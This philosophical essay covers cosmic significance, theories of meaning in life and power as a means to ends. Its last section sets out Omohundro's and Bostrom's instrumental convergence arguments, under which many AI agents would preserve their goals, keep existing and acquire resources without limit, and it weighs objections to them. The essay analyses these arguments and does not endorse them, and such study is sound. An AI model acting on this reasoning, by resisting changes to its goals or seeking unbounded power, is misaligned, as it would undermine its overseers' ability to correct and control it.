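Kahane therefore imagines a device, the orbit turner, that changes the orbits of many planets in faraway galaxies. It makes nothing better or worse, because those planets have no life and never could have any. He admits that we might feel a thrill at first. But then we would notice that everything we care about on Earth was as cosmically insignificant as before, and that our new significance came from choosing between orbits with no reason to prefer one to another. Rolling billions of rocks across the universe seems as pointless as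 Sisyphus's task of rolling one rock up a hill forever.

The example is a good objection to the idea that causal reach is enough for the kind of importance worth wanting. Hughes can accept that objection, since he says that power is only a means. He only has to say that the operator has stopped feeling small, not that she has gained anything.

It is harder to tell by imagining the case whether she would stop feeling small. Hughes points to totalitarian rulers, who sought power regardless of what it would get them. Kahane answers that the feeling of cosmic insignificance comes easily to nearly everyone, including people with no appetite for power, and that power-hungry people want to control other people or have high status, not to move rocks around. This is a good point about dictators, but both philosophers offer only examples, and answering the question requires evidence about what people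 crave.

The operator might also use the device to write her name in planets. I suspect, as many readers may, that plenty of people would want to do this even if nobody could ever read it. Kahane can accept this, because he distinguishes the wish to leave a trace from the wish to be important. But then the size of the universe may trouble people partly because they will leave no trace on it, which would be closer to Hughes's diagnosis than to Kahane's.

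### Reach and value together

Robert Nozick and David Benatar hold a view between these two. On their view, something is important only if its causal impact affects value. The warm air that caused a harmless hurricane fails this test, and so does the orbit turner. Life on Earth also fails it on the cosmic scale, even if we are alone, because we affect nothing beyond the Earth.

Nozick called an event important if its effects make a large difference to value, meaning, or something similar. He thought that chess has value but too little impact to be important. Benatar, in *The Human Predicament*, links significance to making a mark. His examples of people who were important on Earth include Stalin and Pol Pot, though he also considers a stricter version that counts only positive impact. He agrees with Hughes that we lack causal power over the universe but, unlike Hughes, thinks this is a real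 misfortune.

Kahane grants that this view fits the familiar examples. Napoleon became important by affecting many people across a continent, and nobody becomes a figure in world history by staying in a village. But he thinks reach matters only insofar as it lets someone affect more things of value. The mayor of New York City, for example, is more important than the governor of Alaska, who governs far more land but far fewer people. Kahane says chess makes too small a difference to value, compared with other things, to count as important.

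The example of the mayor shows that territory is irrelevant to importance, but it does not show that a person could be important without causal influence, since a mayor affects millions of people. To show that, Kahane needs cases in which something makes a great difference to a whole without affecting its other parts.

Kahane's best example is a mildly pleasant life that ends in a short period of terrible suffering. The suffering cannot affect the years before it, but it makes a great difference to how good the life was. One might object that the suffering did cause the life as a whole to be worse. Kahane replies that if this counts as causing, then what we do on Earth also causes the universe as a whole to be better or worse, so we do have cosmic impact. Benatar would have to explain why the suffering makes a difference to the life but life on Earth makes none to the universe.

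Franz Kafka is a less secure example. He asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his manuscripts, but Brod ignored the request, and Kafka became one of the most influential writers of the twentieth century. Kahane says that if Brod had burned them, Kafka would have been less important but still an extraordinarily important literary figure, although nobody would have known it. That claim depends on whether a novel has value if nobody but its author ever reads it. Someone who thinks the value of a novel lies in reading it can accept everything Kahane says about importance and still conclude that the burned manuscripts would have made very little difference. Kahane admits that actual cases are hard to find, partly because people tend to notice important things, which gives those things further effects.

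The disagreement affects what an agent has reason to do. Suppose a civilisation can use a machine only once, to save either a thousand of its own people or a thousand strangers in another galaxy whose lives are equally valuable. On Kahane's view, both rescues make the same difference to the value of the universe, so they are equally important on the cosmic scale. On Nozick and Benatar's view, there seems to be an extra reason to choose the distant rescue, because it extends the civilisation's effects into the wider universe. It is hard to see why that should count.

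### Benatar's case against Kahane

Benatar argues that nothing we do on Earth has any effect beyond it, so we have no significant impact on the broader universe, and so life on Earth has no significance beyond our planet. Kahane thinks "the broader universe" is ambiguous. It can mean the universe as a whole, of which the Earth is a part, or everything except the Earth. We have no effect on anything beyond the Earth, but it does not follow that we make no difference to the whole.

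Kahane also asks how much causal reach significance requires. An agent need not affect every part of a domain to be significant in it, since Napoleon was important in European history even if his wars did not affect some Finnish village. Even an agent who controlled every planet would affect only a small part of the cosmos. Changing some property of the universe is not enough, because a sneeze gives the universe the property of containing that sneeze. Kahane suggests that the properties that matter most are whether the universe contains anything of value, how much it contains, and whether it is good or bad on the whole, all of which depend on us if we are alone.

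Benatar can reply that he needs no exact threshold, because we obviously fall short of any reasonable one. Our radio signals and space probes have left the solar system, but they hardly count. Kahane accepts this but points out that our descendants might one day explore the galaxy. If exploring it would give them cosmic significance, whatever we do now to make that exploration more or less likely already has some cosmic significance on Benatar's own terms.

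Benatar also objects that having the most value is not the same as having much value. He takes the bowhead whale, which may live for two centuries, to be the longest-lived animal on Earth. Even if it were the longest-lived in the universe, he says, its lifespan would not be immense on a cosmic timescale. Likewise, we could be the most valuable things in the universe without being immensely valuable, and the absence of competitors would not make us more valuable.

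Kahane agrees with all of this but thinks it concerns value, whereas his argument concerns importance. He adds that the comparison with the whale works in his favour. A whale's lifespan is tiny compared with the age of the universe, but if we are alone, the value on Earth is equal to the value of the universe. (In his earlier article he had suggested that being unique would also make us more valuable, as it does an antique statue. The later argument does without that suggestion.)

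Benatar's objection still has some force. Lovett and Riedener's formula implies that a headache in a universe where almost nothing else happens is more important than a murder in a universe full of joy and suffering. They accept this, and Kahane's account seems to have the same implication. But a person who fears that her life is trivial would hardly feel better on learning that little else in the universe mattered. Kahane comes close to admitting this when he says that our significance, if we have it, would be an accident and nothing to be proud of. He thinks it would be a burden, because so much would depend on whether we destroyed ourselves.

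Benatar also objects that if the absence of life elsewhere in the universe makes humans immensely significant, it makes toads impressively significant too. Kahane accepts this because a toad would be astonishing in such a universe.

Finally, Benatar thinks the argument makes human life more significant in the cosmos than on Earth, where llamas and zebras also count. But llamas and zebras are part of the cosmos too. If humans account for 90 of the Earth's 100 units of value and there is no value elsewhere, their share is 90% on both scales. If there is value elsewhere, their share is lower on the cosmic scale, as people usually assume.

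### Whether the lack of reach is a loss

Most published replies to Benatar set aside Kahane's argument and ask whether we should mind our lack of impact on the universe. Trisel (2019), in *How Human Life Matters in the Universe*, concedes that we have very little control beyond the Earth but asks why we should need it. He argues that we cannot tell what difference more control would make unless we know what we would do with it. Newton had no control over anything beyond the Earth, yet he worked out laws of motion that hold throughout the universe.

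Trisel thinks that achievements like Newton's add value to the universe and would stand out to an impartial observer, because stars and electrons never achieve anything. But something can stand out without mattering, as the only stamp collection in the universe would. His argument therefore depends on how valuable the achievements are, and in this respect it resembles Kahane's.

Vitrano (2021) argues that the lack of cosmic meaning is no serious reason for regret, and that Benatar undervalues the meaning people can find on Earth. Benatar himself says in an OUPblog interview that such meaning makes life go much less badly than it otherwise would. *A Kantian critique of Benatar's argument from the cosmic perspective* (2023) rejects his inference from our cosmic situation to the conclusion that our lives are bad, partly on the grounds that good and bad make sense only where there can be reasons.

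Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who writes on meaning in life, grants that we lack cosmic meaning but denies that we should much regret it. Lougheed explains in *Benatar and Metz on cosmic meaning and anti-natalism* that, for Metz, we ought not to regret lacking a good we could never have had, and regret becomes more reasonable the less the world would have had to differ for us to have it. Lougheed is not persuaded, because a life of many thousands of years is also far out of reach, yet it does not seem foolish to regret that nobody gets one.

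Even if Metz is right, his reply comforts only people who cannot have the power to steer stars. Someone who has found working plans for a star-steering machine is very close to having that power. If steering stars is a good, Metz's principle gives her grounds to regret being unable to do it, and presumably a reason to build the machine. Hughes's reply would still apply to her, because he denies that the power is worth anything apart from its uses.

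On Kahane's view, an agent has a reason to want greater reach only if there is something of value for her to affect or create. He concedes that in a universe full of intelligent life, far-reaching influence may be the only way for us to become cosmically important. But importance does not require doing good. In the worked example, the Earth would become roughly as important by taking one unit from each of the other civilisations as by giving one to each.

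## Whether wider influence makes a life more meaningful

A civilisation might become important by robbing its neighbours, but few people would say that this made its citizens' lives more meaningful. Someone who seeks influence so that her life will amount to something may therefore want meaning, which importance alone won't give her. Marit, for example, is a country doctor who has looked after the same four hundred patients for twenty years. Her government offers her the job of directing the national vaccination programme, which protects millions. Would her life be more meaningful if she accepted?

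### Meaning as the good one causes

Smuts (2013), in *The Good Cause Account of the Meaning of Life*, holds that a life is meaningful to the extent that it promotes the good. On this account, whether wider influence would make Marit's life more meaningful depends on how much good she would do in each job. She only has to be causally responsible for the good. She need not intend it or know about it, and it counts even if it would have come about without her.

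Smuts relies heavily on the example of George Bailey, the hero of the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who is close to suicide because the family bank is about to fail. An angel shows him his town as it would have been without him, and George sees how much good he has done. Smuts points out that George's life was meaningful before he saw this. If the angel had never come, George would have died unfulfilled at the end of a meaningful life. So meaning neither consists in a feeling of fulfilment nor requires one.

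Smuts counts the moral worth of what a person does and the value of achievement as well as benefits to other people, which makes his account harder to refute than one that counted only the benefits. A malevolent bungler whose attempts to hurt people keep helping them instead may gain little meaning from the results, because his wickedness counts against them. But Smuts accepts that the bungler has lived a meaningful life if he accidentally helps someone assassinate a genocidal ruler and so saves millions. Smuts also accepts that a kind healer who harms her patients with leeches has not lived a meaningful life.

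Ben Bramble's *Consequentialism about Meaning in Life* (2015) argues that a life as a whole was meaningful if and only if the world was in some way better for the person's having existed, a comparison that Smuts rejects. A life is meaningful at a particular time if and only if the person's surviving then would be good in some way. Nearly everyone passes this test, so the conclusion that wider influence adds meaning also requires that meaning grow with the size of the improvement. This is a natural assumption to add, since admirers of Einstein and Gandhi usually point to how much they changed.

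### Metz on reason and fundamental conditions

In a lecture published by the Mail & Guardian (2010), Thaddeus Metz asks what the lives of Mother Teresa, Mandela, Einstein, Darwin, Dostoyevsky and Picasso have in common that makes them so meaningful. He thinks a consequentialist answer, that they all did a great deal of good, gets some cases wrong. He summarises his alternative in *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (Morioka 2015), a collection of papers on his work.

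One difficulty is that good outcomes can come from terrible acts. *What Good is Meaning in Life?* (Woodard 2017) reports that Metz's examples of acts that take meaning away from a life include killing innocent people and painting with their blood to make a statement about the value of human life. Suppose the paintings turned the public against a war and saved more people than the painter killed. Smuts could count the wickedness of the murders against the painter, but he already allows that enough good can make a wicked man's life meaningful. Metz's full theory excludes meaning that comes from such degrading sacrifices.

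Another difficulty is whether repetition makes a life less meaningful. In the film *Groundhog Day*, a man relives the same day until he fills it with kindness and accomplishment. Metz thinks that repeating even that excellent day for the rest of his life would be less meaningful than moving on. Smuts replies that helping people is just as good the thousandth time. He grants that someone who endlessly composed the same novel would achieve less. He also suspects that endless repetition makes a life less worth living, but he distinguishes this from making it less meaningful. The distinction protects his theory, but it also makes it harder to say what would count against the theory.

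Metz himself thinks that great meaning comes from directing sophisticated reasoning towards fundamental conditions of human existence, those that account for much else about it. For example, gravity and light are fundamental to our environment, and communication and labour to the development of our species. A person can engage with such conditions by discovering them, protecting them or expressing respect for them. Einstein came to understand space and time without changing them, so on this view his life could have had great meaning even if his theory had never had a practical use.

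A consequentialist might answer that knowledge is itself a good, and that Einstein caused a great deal of it. But on that view, the amount of knowledge matters, while Metz cares about its depth. Someone who catalogued every pebble in Norway would add many truths to what is known without understanding anything fundamental. However, according to Glasgow's *The Ordinary Meaningful Life* (2022), Metz also holds that an accomplishment gives a life more meaning the more impact it has.

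### Caring about what one does

Susan Wolf adds a condition that Marit might fail to meet. Her slogan is that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", so a person must be actively engaged in something worthwhile and also care about it. In Wolf's variation on the myth of Sisyphus, rolling his rock scares off vultures that would otherwise devastate a village, but he doesn't know this. Wolf thinks that although he now does a lot of good, his life is no more meaningful.

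Smuts accepts that the vultures make Sisyphus's life somewhat meaningful, and thinks we hesitate to say so because that life would be neither fulfilling nor worth living. He also uses George Bailey as a counterexample to Wolf, since George felt like a failure and yet his life had meaning. That example is weaker than it looks, because George had cared about his town for years and one night of despair does not undo that engagement.

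Brad Hooker gives a better example, of a dying teacher who has greatly improved his students' lives but never cared about teaching because he wanted to do research. His friends try to console him by describing what he did for his students, which suggests that the teaching was meaningful anyway. Glasgow, who sides with Wolf here, thinks the friends are trying to get him to care, and that his teaching would at once become meaningful if he did. But then a change of heart in his last hour could give meaning to decades of teaching, which is at least as odd as saying that the teaching was meaningful all along.

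Even if caring is necessary, Marit might care about both jobs. Glasgow argues that the larger job's size would still add no meaning. He rejects what he calls the escalation premise, that a project adds more meaning to a life the more valuable it is. In his view, a project must be valuable enough not to be a waste of time, and above that threshold only the person's engagement affects how much meaning it adds.

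Some of his cases can't settle whether wider influence makes a life more meaningful. In one, a woman runs a world-changing charity but longs to be at home with her children. In the other, a mother at home longs to run the charity. Both find their lives empty, although the first has far more influence. But if meaning were engagement multiplied by value, both lives would have zero meaning because neither woman is engaged, however much good the charity does. The example is compatible with the premise he wants to reject.

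A different case does test it. A trickster offers you a choice between a life of teaching, children and old friends in your home town and a life in which you cure cancer. You would find the research tedious and lose touch with the people you love, though you would be reasonably happy and take some satisfaction in the work. If you are ten times as engaged at home, but the cure is a thousand times as valuable, multiplying engagement by value gives a higher result for the cure. Glasgow thinks you ought to choose the cure, but that you would sacrifice meaning by doing so.

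Many readers will agree that the researcher's life lacks something. It could be meaning, but it could also be love and friendship, which are good for people apart from any meaning they add. When Glasgow compares two paths that would engage him equally but differ in value, he admits that he would choose the more important one, but denies that it would be more meaningful. He offers this only as an intuition. Neil Levy has the opposite intuition, and reserves the highest kind of meaning for open-ended projects in which supremely valuable goods are at stake.

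Harry Frankfurt puts even more weight on caring. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, a life is meaningful just to the extent that the person cares about or loves something. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), he argues that a life's meaning is distinct from its importance, since a life can have enormous effects and be empty for the person living it, or change very little and be full of meaning.

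Means are useful because they serve ends, but he argues that having ends is also useful, because without them we would have nothing to work for. So when Marit chooses a goal, she should consider what pursuing it would be like as well as what it is worth. A modest goal that uses all her abilities may give her a fuller life than a grand one she could reach by signing forms. It also follows that someone who has the means to do anything but loves nothing gains no meaning from those means.

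The usual objection to Frankfurt's view is that people can care about silly things. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a man devoted to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. Frankfurt can insist that this man's life has meaning for him, but anyone who hopes that influence will make her life worthwhile wants to know whether what she cares about is worth caring about.

### Nagel on larger lives

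In *The Absurd* (1971), Thomas Nagel argues that making a life larger does not make it less absurd, though some people want a larger life for that reason. People complain that nothing they do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replies that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our present doings won't matter then. He adds that if a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one might be infinitely absurd, and that if we are absurd at our present size, it is hard to see why we would be less so if we filled the universe.

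Nagel thinks our lives are absurd because we can't help taking them seriously, yet we can also step back and see that everything we are serious about is open to doubt. A mouse's life isn't absurd, since a mouse can't step back. An agent that steers stars can, and if it decides that steering them serves some great plan, it can ask what the plan is for. Nagel imagines learning that other creatures are raising us for food, and says that having this part in a larger enterprise would not give our lives meaning.

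This is a good argument against seeking influence to escape absurdity, but not against seeking it for other purposes, because the same doubt applies to every aim, including Marit's wish to stay in her village. Nagel also thinks that ordinary justifications come to an end within life. Nobody needs a further reason to take aspirin for a headache, stop a child from touching a hot stove, or protect a million children from measles. If anything, power might make a person more absurd by encouraging him to take himself more seriously. One of Nagel's examples of absurdity is a man whose trousers fall down as he is being knighted.

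### Rivals and stand-ins

Kurt Baier once held that a meaningful life makes an above-average contribution to the betterment of society. Raymond Belliotti objected, as Glasgow reports, that this gives us an incentive to remove everyone who contributes more than we do. If four villagers contribute 8, 10, 12 and 70 units of good, the average is 25, so only the fourth has a meaningful life by this standard. If she dies, the average falls to 10, and the villager who contributes 12 then meets the standard without contributing any more.

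Baier could reply that a villager who kills her is responsible for the loss. His contribution would then be 12 minus 70, or −58, which removes the incentive to murder her, but he would still have a reason to want her to emigrate.

Smuts avoids this problem because he counts the good a person causes, whatever anyone else contributes. But he also ignores what would have happened otherwise, which creates a milder version of the problem. Suppose Marit gets up early every day and sees a colleague's patients before he arrives, though he would have treated them equally well. She now causes more good and he causes less, so on Smuts's view meaning seems to have passed from his life to hers. If she got the patients by lying, Smuts could count the lie against her, but she does nothing wrong by getting up early.

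On Bramble's account of whole lives, Marit's life gains no meaning from this, because without her the colleague would have treated the same patients. His account of meaning at a time is more open to objection if meaning grows with the amount of good at stake. Marit would then make her present life more meaningful by dismissing the only deputy who could replace her, because a great deal would depend on her surviving the week, even though the dismissal makes the programme worse.

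Smuts has a strong reason for ignoring whether someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose that without Hitler another Nazi would have carried out the same genocide, and that Hitler once gave a hungry child a hot meal. If we compare the actual world with one without him, the only difference he made was the meal, so his life counts as meaningful. Smuts rightly finds this absurd. Someone who does a terrible thing is responsible for it even if another person would have done it instead, and Smuts sees no reason to treat good deeds differently.

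This is convincing about what a person has already done, but Marit is still deciding what to do. If another candidate would run the programme just as well, and no doctor would replace her in the village, her patients give her a reason to stay and the children who need vaccines give her no reason to leave. If she leaves anyway, she could later rightly see the vaccinations as her own work, even though the children's need gave her no reason to take them on.

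### What the agent's own doing adds

Robert Nozick imagined a "result machine" that produces in the world any result its user would have produced. If Marit could vaccinate the whole country by pressing a button, would her life be as meaningful as if she had spent ten years organising the vaccinations?

Smuts doubts that she would have caused the result in the relevant sense. If the machine produced a novel, its builders might be the real authors, and her pressing the button might be only a background condition, like oxygen in a case of arson. He also argues that pressing a button is too easy to be an achievement. But in the film *Total Recall*, the hero has to risk his life to reach a switch that gives Mars a breathable atmosphere, and Smuts thinks that pressing that switch would add meaning to a life.

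The appeal to achievement explains why someone who saves millions by pressing an easy button gains less meaning from it, but not why she should gain little. Smuts allows that the bungler who accidentally saved millions had a meaningful life, and the life of someone who saves millions on purpose is surely at least as meaningful. If Smuts replies that she may not have been a genuine cause of the rescue, he has to explain why the bungler was.

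Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives a fuller account of what the button lacks. On her view, an achievement is a difficult process that leads to a product, and the agent must cause the product competently, which requires understanding how her activity brings it about. The home run that Frankie hits with his eyes shut is not an achievement. Bradford thinks that exerting the will and using reason are good in themselves, so an achievement can have value even if its product has none. Like the view that overcoming resistance is good in itself, her view gives people a reason to gain skill but no reason to prefer far-reaching results to local ones.

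The importance of motive also suggests that causing good isn't enough. The encyclopedia describes someone who takes an axe from a madman and so protects the people nearby. Most of us would think this gave his life some meaning, until we learned that he only wanted to steal the axe. Smuts could say that theft has negative moral worth, but the theft seems too minor to cancel the value of several lives. A more natural explanation is that he wasn't trying to save them.

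Not everyone accepts that meaning depends on agency. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl imagined an ape that researchers puncture again and again to make a life-saving serum. Smuts thinks the ape's life is meaningful because the serum saves hundreds of people. Some recent philosophers think that being loved can add meaning to a life. Oliva (2021) argues in *Causation and the Narrative Meaning of Life* that the meaning of a life story depends partly on events and people outside the protagonist's control. If these views are right, some meaning comes from what happens to us, and more control would not necessarily make a life more meaningful.

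The example of the ape helps separate influence from control. The ape's existence matters to the people it saves, who might well be grateful. But a person who learned that her whole life had been useful in this way, without her knowledge or consent, would probably feel she had missed something. She might be glad the patients lived but wish she had chosen to save them.

### Importance as a personal good

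In *Importance, Fame, And Death*, Kahane argues that importance can be good for the important person even if she gets nothing else from it. He thinks importance can satisfy a wish for one's existence to matter that a happy and meaningful life may not. Bill and Hillary Clinton may lead more meaningful lives out of office, but we would understand if they felt a loss. Someone who raises a flourishing family despite hardship deserves admiration from those who know her, though not the whole world's attention.

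Kahane's two conditions, that the impact be positive and that it reflect the person's own agency, exclude a lazy laboratory technician whose carelessness starts a deadly epidemic. He suspects that people who assassinate leaders to become important are wrong to think they gain anything by it. But he does not hold these conditions firmly. He mentions the alternative view that even a harmful impact is good for the person who makes it, though she has overwhelming moral reasons not to make it. He also expects some people to see value in being the person whose rare mutation leads to a cure.

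Influence does not have to last long to be important. Kahane imagines a spiritual leader who appears in humanity's last decade and guides everyone to enlightenment before the species dies out. She would be extremely important in human history, although her influence would last only a few years.

Kahane distinguishes between whether importance is worth having and whether it is a worthy aim. A scientist who might cure cancer should above all want there to be a cure, because of the suffering it would prevent. She may also want, less strongly, to be the one who finds it and, less strongly still, for people to appreciate what she did. But it would be vicious to want the cure only if she were the one to find it, or only for the applause. Kahane compares the acceptable wishes to wanting one's own happiness, which is also self-centred but few people condemn.

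This ordering also limits what a rival can reasonably hope for. Kahane says that people can want to stand out without wanting others to stand out less. That is true of what people want, but if importance is a personal good, then Shakespeare's early death would have been good for Ben Jonson in one respect, because it would have made Jonson more important. Kahane can accept this and add that Jonson has a much stronger reason to hope that Shakespeare lives, because the plays would otherwise be lost.

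### The reasons for taking the post

Suppose Marit would save more lives as director than anyone else who might take the job. That gives her a strong reason to accept, whichever theory of meaning in life is true. Whether she also has a reason to accept for her own sake depends on the theory.

That further reason exists only if meaning is worth having. Woodard doubts that philosophers can show meaning to be both good for its own sake, as most of them think, and distinct from other goods. The standard examples of meaningful lives are also good in other ways. Gandhi's was morally good and Einstein's advanced knowledge, so it is unclear what separate value their meaning adds. Woodard explores the possibility that meaning is valuable only for what it leads to. If so, meaning gives Marit a reason to take the post only insofar as it would help to bring about other goods. Even if meaning is a separate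 good, the lives she would save matter far more than the meaning that saving them would add to her own life.

Smuts's account gives an agent some reason to seek any position in which she would cause more good, even if somebody else would fill it just as well. If meaning grows with the size of the improvement, Bramble's account gives her a reason only when things would go better with her in the position than without her. Neither account gives her a reason to want influence that she can't use for good.

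Metz's theory supports taking the post if it lets her use her reason to protect something fundamental, such as health, on which most human activities depend. But she might do better by staying in the village and working out how a disease spreads. For Wolf and Frankfurt, it matters whether she would care about the work. If she loves treating patients and dreads committees, her life might become less meaningful as her influence grew. Glasgow would add that even if she loved both jobs equally, the programme's size would not make it more meaningful.

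Kahane thinks importance gives her a reason too, if she has a realistic chance of achieving it, because it is irrational to devote great effort to a goal that is out of reach. But this reason has to give way to the more impartial ones. If it always does, her wish to matter can decide which job she should choose only when everyone else would be equally well off either way.

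## Power as a means to other ends

Marit's best reason for taking the post is that she could protect more children with it. Most people who want power want it for something, and nobody in these disputes denies that it can be useful. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, defined power by its usefulness, as a man's present means to future goods. In the chapter of *Leviathan* called *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, he lists faculties such as strength, prudence and eloquence among these means. Others, such as riches, reputation and friends, help a man to acquire more, so Hobbes thinks power increases as it proceeds, like a heavy body gathering speed.

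He also saw that how useful a means is depends on circumstances. A good general is highly valued when war is near, and an honest judge in peacetime. Riches count as power only for a man who is generous with them, because hoarded riches win him no friends and tempt others to rob him.

### Why keeping power may require more of it

In the next chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes attributes to everyone "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He argues that even a man content with moderate power may need more, because without it he cannot be sure of keeping what he has.

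Two chapters later in *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains the source of the danger. People are roughly equal in strength and cunning, so each can hope to get what another has. If two people want something only one can have, they become enemies. Where there is no government, a man who plants a good field must expect others to band together and take it, and his safest course is to master them first. Some neighbours also enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. So even people who would gladly live "within modest bounds" cannot survive for long by defence alone.

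This gives a person with modest aims a reason to seek a great deal of power, but only while nobody can keep the peace. Hobbes thought a government strong enough to overawe everyone would remove the need to strike first. Likewise, Ines doesn't have to take over the whole cellar to secure her heating if the landlord would stop anyone who stole her key.

### Means to aims one does not yet have

Hobbes's farmer knows what he wants to protect, but John Rawls, the twentieth-century American political philosopher, imagined people who do not know their own aims. They choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", which also hides from each of them who they are. Rawls thought they would still want what he called primary goods, including liberties, opportunities, powers, income and wealth, because these are useful for almost any plan of life, and he assumed they would want more of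 them rather than less.

Rawls replied that nobody would force a person who turns out to want very little, such as a monk, to accept more. This is true of money, which the monk could leave in the bank, but power over others is harder to leave unused. If Ines holds the only key to something her neighbours need, they will ask her to use it whether or not she wants to. Power over others also differs from most liberties because people cannot all have it over each other, even if everyone has a reason to want it.

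In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the political philosopher Ian Carter similarly argues that freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things we are free to do. One of his reasons is that freedom is useful as a means even when we do not know what we will use it for, because we cannot foresee what we will want or which options will matter. A tenant who has never needed the loft may be glad to have access to it when the roof leaks. This gives an agent a reason to keep options open, but the reason is weak if the agent's aims are fixed and its surroundings are mostly predictable. It also does not show that every further option is worth pursuing.

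### Omohundro and Bostrom on artificial agents

Steve Omohundro applied the same idea to advanced AI systems, whose goals we might not know. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, reports that Omohundro used "basic drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom prefers to speak of instrumental goals. He points out that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so helps them avoid trouble that would interfere with much else they want.

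Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi will probably calculate more of them if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, gets better technology, or gets more matter and energy.

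The claim that an agent has reason to preserve its goals is controversial. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that an agent that abandons its goal does not fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal and nothing requires the agent to serve it. One might reply that the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to allow the change. In any case, the objection does not apply to the other items on the list.

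Bostrom qualifies the thesis more than summaries of it usually indicate. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. Intelligence can also become less useful, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. Better technology can harm someone's interests, as mechanised looms harmed handloom weavers. Agents that cannot easily gather or use resources may often do better to leave them alone.

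His boldest claim is that an extremely wide range of goals would lead a superintelligent agent to acquire resources without limit if it had mature technology and no serious rivals. Such an agent could settle much of the observable universe by building one probe that copies itself. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use distant resources to defend the planet and to work out how best to run it.

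### How a reason passes from an end to a means

These arguments all assume that a reason for an end is also a reason for the means. Raz (2005) gives a careful version of this assumption in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, arguing that if we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have reason to follow any one, but only one, of the plans that would make it possible. Someone with a reason to be in Oxford has a reason to drive, or to take the train or the bus, but not to do all three. So if power is one of several routes to an end, the reason to seek it may disappear once the agent has taken another.

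The reason to pursue a means also disappears if the plan would not work. Raz imagines having a reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island today. If a strike has grounded flights, he has no reason to buy a plane ticket, although he still has a reason to see her. The reason for the means also disappears when stronger reasons outweigh the reason for the end. If he can see only one of three films and two are better than the third, he has no reason to buy a ticket for the third, even if it is good.

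Raz holds that adopting an end does not by itself create a reason. Deciding to kill someone does not give a would-be murderer a reason to poison him. Annabel, who cares only about her career, has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old whether or not feeding the child is one of her ends. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) similarly objects that if adopting ends gave us reasons, we could create reasons by an act of will. It recommends the alternative view that whatever counts in favour of the end counts in favour of the means. In *Instrumental Rationality*, a later reply to critics, Raz allows that having worthwhile ends can affect what reasons we have.

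On a desire-based view, the murderer does have a reason, though better reasons outweigh it. Raz would call him irrational if he kept his plan and refused to take the means, but only in the sense that his attitudes would be inconsistent. This difference affects how we read Bostrom, who uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and sets aside whether an agent's goals are reasonable. If further digits of pi are worthless, on Raz's view an agent that calculates them has no reason to gather resources for it, but the agent may do so anyway and be just as dangerous.

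*Instrumental Rationality* (2013), John Brunero and Niko Kolodny's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects cases in which a reason to pursue an end does not simply carry over to the means. In one, a person ought to take a job in Alaska, but flying there would cost more than the job pays, and a merchant ship offers free passage. In another, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book but almost certainly won't write the review if he accepts the commission. He seems to have less reason to accept than a colleague who would write it. Someone who seeks high office to pass a reform but will probably lose interest once elected is in much the same position.

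A means can also be superfluous. Suppose a doctor is about to relieve a patient's pain with a drug. A second drug would neutralise the first, then combine with it to relieve the pain in a different way. There seems to be no reason to give the second drug, however cheap it is. Power can be superfluous in the same way if it would change how an agent reaches its end but not whether it does.

The case most relevant to people who accumulate power concerns Kenny, who wants to bake a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf is one way of baking a loaf, but it would leave no flour for the cake. A campaigner can likewise use up so many years and concessions getting into office that she has none left for the cause.

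### What a capability is worth

Suppose an agent has a goal worth 100 units and can acquire a capability at a cost of 10. If V is the value of the goal, p₀ the chance of success without the capability, p₁ the chance with it, and c the cost, then

net gain = V × (p₁ − p₀) − c

| Situation | Value of the goal | Chance without | Chance with | Gain | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success is uncertain | 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 20 | 10 | +10 |
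| Success is already likely | 100 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| The goal is worth less | 40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| A cheaper means is available | 100 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 15 | 3 | +12 |
| A rival is about to arm | 100 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 25 | 10 | +15 |

When the chance of success without the capability is 0.50, the capability is worth getting. When that chance is 0.95, the capability can add at most 5 units, so the agent has a pro tanto reason to get it, but what the agent would give up outweighs that reason. The less demanding means helps less than the original one but is the better choice because its net gain is larger. If the goal is worthless, the agent gains nothing from the capability, however much it would improve the chance of success.

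Now suppose the agent can buy the capability repeatedly, and each purchase helps half as much as the one before. The first raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.70, the second to 0.80, and the third to 0.85. At 10 units each, the second purchase breaks even and the third makes a loss. If the price falls to 1 unit, the first five purchases are worth making. If the price is zero, the agent never has a reason to stop, although no number of purchases will raise the chance above 0.90.

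Bostrom relies on this last possibility when he discusses an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there were really 32. Each check would help less than the last, but if checking had no downside for the agent and it had nothing better to do, it would keep checking. An agent with a limited goal may therefore still want resources without limit. Bostrom argues that an impatient agent may too, since it cares less about later resources but also cares less about what it would later have to give up to get them.

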